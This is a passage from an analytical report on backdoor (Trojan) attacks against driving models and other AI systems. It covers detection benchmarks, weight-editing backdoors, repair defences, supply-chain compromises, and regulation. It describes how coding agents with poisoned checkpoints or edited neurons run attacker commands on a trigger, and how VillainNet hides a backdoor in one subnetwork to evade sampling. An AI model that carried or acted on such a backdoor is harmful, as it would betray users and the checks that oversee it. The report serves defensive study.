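In the two lava rounds, which tested reinforcement learning, the model had to cross a grid to a goal without stepping in lava. The trigger in the July round changed all the numbers that described the scene and made the model walk into the lava. The trigger in the August round was five lava squares in the shape of a cross, a pattern that could also occur naturally.

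A team at the research institute SRI detected these backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. It measured how small changes in the input affected the model's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. Clean models responded to lava as something to avoid, while poisoned ones had a weaker aversion even when no trigger was present. A second network learned this difference from examples of both. It also worked in the August round without adjustment. (The description of the method gives AUCs of 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 1.00.)

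A perfect score at detecting backdoors in grid-world models is weak evidence that detection would work on cars. The models in the July round averaged about 0.3 megabytes, and their backdoors reversed the goal they had learned. A backdoor that makes a car turn slightly beside one billboard need not change how its model values collisions in general.

An October 2024 round was closer to driving. A simulated wheeled robot with lidar drove towards a target while other objects moved around it. The robot controlled its wheels continuously instead of choosing from a list of actions. The trigger was a set of objects that flanked or followed the robot. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned robot chased the obstacle it should have avoided. The programme trained 240 models for this round, but the list of trigger-reconstruction scores does not include the round.

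The testers also tried to make every model accurate and hard to fool with adversarial examples, so that detectors would not mistake ordinary weaknesses for backdoors. False alarms were still a major problem, and they might be more common among driving models whose developers took less care.

Detectors often failed under new conditions. When NIST tested detectors from three of the image rounds on models from the other two, most worked well only on models from their own round, although one team's detectors became more general over time. The detectors handled different network designs and datasets, but were extremely sensitive to training settings, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible but no single safeguard is enough. They recommend independent testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

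### When most alarms are false

Half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, probably a far higher share than a developer would see in practice. Suppose a company checks 200 models, 2 of them poisoned, with a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On average, it would flag 1.8 poisoned models and 9.9 clean ones, so only about 2 of its roughly 12 alarms would be correct. If 100 of the 200 models were poisoned, the same detector would raise 95 alarms on average, and 90 would be correct.

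This hypothetical detector is better than most of those in the table. If the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned models followed bell curves of equal width, a detector would need an AUC of about 0.98 to catch 90% of poisoned models with a 5% false-alarm rate. With an AUC of 0.91, it would catch about 60% at the same false-alarm rate.

An alarm is still a good reason to investigate. If the company gave the 12 flagged models a second test with the same error rates, about 2 would be flagged again, and on average 1.6 of those would be poisoned. That assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a natural weakness in a clean model could trigger both. In TrojAI, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, but the gains were less consistent on the models NIST had held back.

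### Backdoors written into the weights

Clean training data does not rule out a backdoor if someone can alter the model after training. In *TrojanMaxxing* (November 2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues showed that AI agents can plant backdoors in vision-language models by editing their weights directly, without poisoned data or further training. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) studies the same ability in other networks, including one for image recognition. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) traces the idea of editing weights in image classifiers to work from 2020.

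Dabholkar and colleagues attacked models that moderate images or read documents, so the success rates of their attacks don't apply directly to driving. But the altered models performed almost exactly as well as the originals on clean inputs, and would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. A developer therefore needs some way to confirm that the weights in the car are the ones training produced. Signing the weights as soon as training ends would expose later changes, as long as the attacker can't also use the signing key.

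The team tested two defences. One was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, so the rounding might erase a small edit. One altered model kept a 100% attack success rate at both levels of rounding and still responded normally to clean inputs. In most other cases, rounding stopped the trigger from working as intended but also degraded the model's responses to clean inputs.

In the other defence, an AI agent audited the weights without running the model or seeing a clean copy. It flagged all seven altered models and none of the clean ones, but seven out of seven is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 59%. The auditor also relied on signs of local editing, such as a few layers with abnormal values. Poisoned training may alter weights more widely, so the result does not show that an audit would catch an ordinary Trojan attack.

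### Repairing a model or filtering what it sees

Discarding an expensive model because of one alarm is unattractive, so the later TrojAI rounds also tested repairs. Fine-pruning removes neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor and then retrains the network. Selective amnesia retrains it on clean pictures with random labels until it forgets both its task and the trigger, then teaches it the task again. The programme scored repairs by what it called fidelity:

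fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A is the attack success rate, C is accuracy on clean inputs, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. A repair that cut attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 90% would score 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76.

Other defences don't change the model but check each input as it arrives. STRIP blends the incoming image with several others in turn and records the model's output each time. The outputs for an ordinary sign should vary, while a strong trigger may force the same output every time, so STRIP treats unusually steady outputs as suspicious. This test would be harder to apply to steering, because a clean model on a straight road might steer straight ahead whichever road scenes were mixed in.

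SRI's method, PSMA, compares the model's internal activity on the incoming image with its activity on up to 300 reference images. A separate network then rejects the image or corrects the activity. SRI trained this network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, and entered it in a later image-classification round.

| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
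|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting images | 20% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The text gives 0.94 for the last fidelity score.) Correction did best, but the round had only 24 test models, and none of them drove a car. Rejection has the further drawback that a car in traffic must do something while it waits for an acceptable image. At 20 images per second, a filter that wrongly rejected 1% of them would interrupt the model every five seconds on average.

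The quality of the reference images also matters. In a separate experiment on street-sign models using the correcting version, attacks still succeeded 17.8% of the time with suitable references, 25.7% when 5 of the 300 references were poisoned, and 29.0% when the references came from a different kind of scene. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because some of it may survive any of these repairs.

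### Clean references for reinforcement learning

Two defences for reinforcement learning, state sanitization and BIRD, also need a clean reference. State sanitization starts with observations from an environment that contains no trigger. It finds the directions in which those observations normally vary, and removes everything else from each new observation before the model receives it. If P stands for this filter, s for a normal observation and u for a trigger that lies entirely outside the normal directions, then

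P(s + u) = P(s)

and the model never registers the trigger. Suppose that a car's observation has three numbers: its speed, its distance from the lane centre and a third that is always zero in clean driving. The filter would erase a trigger that set the third number to 1. It would not affect a trigger that consisted of a particular speed at a particular distance from the centre, because both numbers vary in normal driving.

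BIRD checks a trained model by running it in a clean environment and searching for a pattern that reproduces the effects of a backdoor, much as trigger reconstruction does for classifiers. If the result looks suspicious, BIRD retrains the model so that it stops responding to the pattern.

Rathbun and colleagues note that later work found both defences unreliable. Neither suits a developer whose only data come from a malicious simulator. Recordings from a real vehicle or a second simulator could serve as the clean reference, but the defence would then have to distinguish a trigger from harmless differences between the two sources.

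## Deployed systems, incidents and proposed scenarios

No confirmed Trojan attack on a car in ordinary road use appears to have been made public by early December 2026. This judgement is based on news coverage and published research, not on a full check of crash databases, regulators' files or companies' internal investigations. Any of those could contain a case that nobody has recognised or disclosed.

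### What the lack of a known case can show

The lack of a known case is good evidence that attacks are rare only if someone would probably have noticed one. Suppose that each attack independently has a one in ten chance of being recognised and published by investigators. The chance of hearing about none would be 90% after one attack, 35% after ten and 0.5% after fifty. If the chance per attack were only one in a hundred, the chance of hearing about none after fifty would be about 60%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, so it is hard to rule out anything except very frequent attacks. A backdoor that nobody has triggered yet would not show up at all.

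A triggered backdoor can look like an ordinary fault. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), US regulators are investigating nearly 2,900 robotaxis run by Waymo to find out whether a software fix worked, because the cars reportedly kept passing stopped school buses illegally. The cause is much more likely to be a gap in training or a software mistake than sabotage. But a car with a backdoor might behave the same way, driving well until it met a distinctive object such as a stopped school bus, with its flashing lights and extended stop sign.

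To tell a Trojan attack from an ordinary model failure, investigators would need the car's sensor recordings and the exact weights it was running. They could then replay the scene with and without the suspicious object, and compare the results with those of a model trained without the suspect data. To prove an attack, they would also have to find the poisoned examples or the tampered code. The crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, cover details such as speed, weather and damage, but not how the company trained its model. If retraining fixes the problem, a company has little reason to look further, and it may discard the old weights that investigators would need.

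There may also be few attacks to find. Someone who wants to mislead a car can try an adversarial example, which requires no access to training. A Trojan attacker has to poison a model months or years before using the Trojan, and hope that the developer doesn't replace the model before then.

### Open simulators, data and ready-made models

CARLA comes without a ready-made driving model, so many researchers who study the testing of self-driving cars use code and weights from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) describes a free package of nine of these driving models, including versions of NEAT, one of the programs that Wong and colleagues attacked with patches. The user chooses a model, a vehicle and a route, and the package returns steering, throttle and brake commands for each frame. A backdoor in one of these models could distort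 the results of many studies, but it would not endanger anyone on a road.

At the time, the competition still used version 0.9.10 of CARLA, although version 0.9.15 was available. Researchers often keep using old versions because a new one can break old experiments. Removing malicious code from only the latest release of a simulator would therefore not protect everyone who uses it.

Anyone can propose a change to the CARLA simulator's public source code, but only its maintainers can accept it. Outsiders have less opportunity to alter large public driving datasets such as nuScenes, Argoverse and the Waymo Open Dataset, because the companies behind them recorded the data and control the official copies. An attacker would have to compromise one of these companies or persuade developers to download an altered copy.

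Developers who use learned simulators can end up relying on data that strangers have edited. Liu and colleagues' survey of world-model security lists UrbanWorld, which builds three-dimensional cities for driving simulation from OpenStreetMap data, text and images. Anyone with a free account can edit OpenStreetMap, although its volunteers correct vandalism, and a false street is not a backdoor.

Much less is public about commercial vehicles. Large developers such as Waymo and Tesla collect data with their own fleets and build their own simulators. They seldom disclose which outside code, data or weights go into the model in the car, or how they check this material. The standard licences for nuScenes, Argoverse and the Waymo Open Dataset allow only non-commercial use, so a study that poisons one of these datasets does not show that the same files would reach a production car.

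In January 2026, NVIDIA announced Alpamayo, a family of open driving models, simulation tools and recorded drives. NVIDIA expects developers to adapt the main model and use it as a teacher for smaller models that run in cars, rather than run it in a car itself. A backdoor in the teacher would not automatically pass to a smaller model. If the trigger never appeared in the scenes that the teacher labelled, the smaller model would have no examples of the target action to copy.

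### Real attacks on software that AI developers use

Attackers have repeatedly compromised software that AI developers rely on. In June 2026, Microsoft disabled more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers put malware in them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, reports that someone had forgotten to change compromised credentials. Antipov (2026), in *73 репозитория за 105 секунд* ("73 repositories in 105 seconds"), writes that hackers broke into Microsoft's projects twice and that the malicious code targeted developers who work with AI.

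In an earlier case, in December 2024, attackers inserted a cryptocurrency-mining program into official releases of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library for object detection. They tampered with the automated process that builds the library, so the malicious code was in the package that users installed but not in the source code on GitHub.

Neither attack is publicly known to have planted a backdoor in a model, but malware on a developer's computer could give an attacker the access that some Trojan attacks need. SleeperNets, for instance, edits stored rewards on the training machine. Both attacks show that malicious code can get into a trusted project, and an outsider might add an attack like Daze to a legitimate simulator in the same way.

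In February 2026, Microsoft distinguished malicious code in a model's files, which a scanner can look for, from behaviour the model learned, which is harder to detect.

### Microsoft's experiments with coding agents

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published several studies of backdoors in AI coding agents, which can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

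*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the threat from checkpoints. The attacker fine-tunes an open model on recordings of coding tasks, some of them poisoned, and publishes the result. When the agent reads text containing a trigger during a task, it issues a harmful command, which the surrounding software executes. In tests with two models and three coding programs, the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

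The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary coding, but a short period of reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Some poisoned models even scored better than the clean baseline on standard tests, which would have given users a good reason to download them. Syros and colleagues add that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint has no backdoor. The backdoor's survival suggests that a driving company should not count on further training to remove one. However, the attacker chose the extra training in this case, and a dishonest supplier who provided only data would not control that step.

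Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) summarises work in which another Microsoft team planted backdoors without any training, by editing fewer than ten neurons that rarely become active. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run an attacker's program. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). An attacker would need permission to change the stored weights, and might get it through a compromised account or storage system.

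Microsoft advises developers to compare each checkpoint with the model it came from. Normal fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while neurons implanted by an attacker produce large changes in a few places. A car company could use the same comparison to detect edits made after training, but it would not detect a backdoor that poisoned data or a malicious simulator had introduced during training.

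The parallel between coding agents and driving is weaker in other ways. A single command from a coding agent can wipe a disk or install malware, but one wrong steering output may have no effect, or a route check may overrule it. A text trigger reaches a coding agent exactly as the attacker wrote it, while a roadside object looks different as distance and lighting change. Coding models are also easy to swap, because many programs issue commands in the same standard way. A driving model has to suit a particular vehicle and set of sensors, so a version that a stranger offers as an improvement would have fewer potential users.

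Microsoft recommends running an agent's code in isolation and asking a person to approve risky actions. But nobody can approve each decision a car makes, because it has to brake or steer within a fraction of a second.

### Seven proposed scenarios

Researchers, journalists and press offices have suggested many ways someone might use a Trojan to attack traffic. The table pairs seven of them with the strongest evidence for each. The hijacked robotaxi scenario comes from publicity for an attack that *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested on still images.

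| Attacker or scenario | Access needed | Trigger | Target action | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious simulator developer | Code of a simulator that others use for training | An object added to the scene | Drive into a junction at full speed | Rathbun and colleagues: target action in 92.3% of simulated tests, and filmed runs with small robots |
| Poisoned data supplier | A small share of the training images | Two traffic cones, one on its side | Leave the lane | Han and colleagues: a real unmanned vehicle hit a bush in one demonstration |
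| Compromised fleet data logger | Recordings that engineers use to tune a controller | A car ahead that repeatedly speeds up and slows down | Overreact and hit another car | Burbano and colleagues: crashes in CARLA and between two small robots |
| Roadside billboard | The model itself, before its release | A particular picture on the billboard | Turn right | Liu, Ma and colleagues: a simulated car left the track, in an unreported number of runs |
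| Staged insurance crash | The whole training process | A series of manoeuvres by another car | Crash | Yu and Liu: crashes in 98.5% to 100% of triggered runs, in a simplified simulator |
| Induced congestion | The training process | Certain speeds and positions of nearby cars | Brake and accelerate so that jams return | Wang and colleagues: waves of congestion on simulated circuits |
| Hijacked robotaxi | Training or weights of an adaptive network | A black square on a sign, while the car uses one version of the network | Misread the sign (in the scenario, obey a hijacker) | Oygenblik and colleagues: about 99% success on still images, without a vehicle |

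Only the first three scenarios have any evidence from real machines, and none has a measured crash rate on a road.

Nobody in these studies tampered with a real data logger. One car in a fleet of 2,900 would supply only about 0.03% of the recordings if every car contributed equally. Kalra and colleagues altered 2.31% of the data in their racing game, a share that would require 67 cars recording only poisoned data. Souri and colleagues succeeded 44% of the time after poisoning only 0.05% of a large photograph collection, which would correspond to two cars. But they used a similar network to calculate their altered images carefully, and somebody who tampered with a logger might not be able to do that. These percentages come from very different tasks, so the range of two to 67 cars only shows how uncertain the threat is.

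Developers also often pick out rare or difficult moments from their cars' recordings to train on, and poisoned clips might be over-represented among those. Liu and colleagues describe a further risk, in which a system stores the result of an attack as legitimate experience. If a car swerved at a trigger and the developer later trained on that recording without correcting it, the new model would get another example of the planted rule.

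A fraudster has an obvious motive to stage a crash but probably would not need a backdoor. People already stage crashes with human drivers by braking suddenly in front of them. A self-driving car is an awkward target because its cameras would record the other vehicle's movements. The fraudster would also need an accomplice with access to the model's training. The dishonest data annotator in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* would be a more realistic accomplice than someone who runs the whole training process, but that attack needs two cars to trigger it.

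Causing congestion would require the largest operation. One car that brakes badly can disrupt traffic on a one-lane circuit, but on a multi-lane road other drivers can go around it. An attacker would probably need many poisoned cars and enough vehicles to trigger them at the same time. A company would then have many similar incidents to investigate, making the attack easier to discover.

### VillainNet and the robotaxi hijack

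VillainNet attacks a SuperNet, a neural network that contains many smaller subnetworks. A device can switch between them as conditions change. Oygenblik and colleagues give the example of a car that drives slowly in a storm and has time to use a large, accurate subnetwork, then switches to a faster, less accurate one when the weather clears. A SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks, which share weights and so take up much less storage than separate models would.

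A SuperNet's subnetworks share weights, which makes it hard to confine a backdoor to one of them. In one experiment, researchers trained a SuperNet on German traffic signs until it classified about 96% of clean signs correctly. They then added a black square to 10% of the training images. Ordinary poisoning gave nearly every subnetwork they sampled an attack success rate close to 100%, so a defender could have found the backdoor by testing almost any of them. When they poisoned only one medium-sized subnetwork, the attack still worked more than half the time in all but the smallest of the others.

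VillainNet solves this problem for the attacker by training the chosen subnetwork to respond to the trigger and the others not to. The strength of the training on the others depends on how similar they are to the chosen one in amount of computation, design and number of shared weights. In the traffic-sign experiment, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in the chosen subnetwork and about as often as chance in the others. (The paper gives chance as 3.2%, but one class out of 43 would be 2.3%.) The highest success rate in the study was about 99%.

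A defender who sampled subnetworks at random had to test an average of 66 before finding the backdoor, and as many as 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If each sample is independent and equally likely to reveal the backdoor, about 1.5% of subnetworks would reveal it in the average case, and the defender would need about 200 samples for a 95% chance of finding it. Detectors in the TrojAI object-detection rounds had ten minutes per model. At that speed, 66 tests would take 11 hours and 200 would take about 33. This would be inconvenient but practical for a company that trains driving models, provided that its detector works on each subnetwork. The company could also start with the few subnetworks that its cars use most.

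*Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, a press release from the researchers' university, Georgia Tech, is much more alarming than the paper. It compares the search to looking for one needle among 10 quintillion straws, although the paper's average of 66 tests implies that there are far more needles. It also describes the backdoor as a threat to any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, but the attack is specific to SuperNets. The car in the storm is a motivating example in the paper, not a system that a company has deployed.

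The experiments do not support the release's further suggestion that rain could activate the backdoor in a robotaxi and let hackers hold the passengers hostage by threatening a crash. They made a network give the wrong label to a picture with a black square on it. They did not involve driving a car, and the attacker gained no way to steer a vehicle or communicate with its passengers. A backdoor produces an action that the attacker chose during training, so it does not give the attacker remote control of the car. In the traffic-sign experiment, rain alone would not have activated the backdoor, because the black square also had to be in the picture.

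In the hostage scenario, a hijacker would need to break into the taxi's communications or controls, and might then not need a backdoor. A more plausible extension of the research is a car that misreads a marked sign only in bad weather, which its developer could easily miss in tests on dry roads. Oygenblik reports that the conference's reviewers awarded the study a badge for reproducible results. This is a good reason to trust the study's measurements, but it has no bearing on the hostage scenario.

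### What rules and standards ask for

Of the four documents relevant to the security of training data and simulators, only UN Regulation 155 is binding, and only where governments apply it. In the European Union, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. To get approval for a type of vehicle, a manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks, including risks from suppliers. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles for attacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. These reports are not published, so an authority could know of an attack that the public does not.

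The regulation's list of threats includes compromised parts or supplies and weaknesses introduced during software development. It does not specifically name training data or simulators, so manufacturers have to recognize for themselves that the list covers them. The United States does not apply the regulation, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

Many manufacturers follow ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, to show that they comply with Regulation 155. It requires them to analyze possible threats and agree with each supplier on who does which security work. It also covers tools that can affect a vehicle's cybersecurity. A training simulator fits that description, so a company could reasonably use this requirement to insist on inspecting one. However, the standard does not prescribe a test for backdoors.

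ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it specify what a dataset should contain, check the data against that specification and analyse how errors or gaps could cause harm. It also covers confidence in the software tools used to build a model. The standard mainly addresses accidental failure. Its data checks are good at finding missing night scenes or careless labels, but they would probably not have caught the correctly labelled poisoned data in *Bait and Switch*.

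The US standards agency NIST published the latest edition of its voluntary taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which covers AI in general, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by what the attacker controls, such as the training data, labels, model or source code. It also discusses cleaning training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting finished models, and suggests that publishers provide hashes of their files. A simulator like the one in the Daze experiments does not fit neatly into the taxonomy's attack categories, because its author controls the simulator's source code but not the developer's training program.
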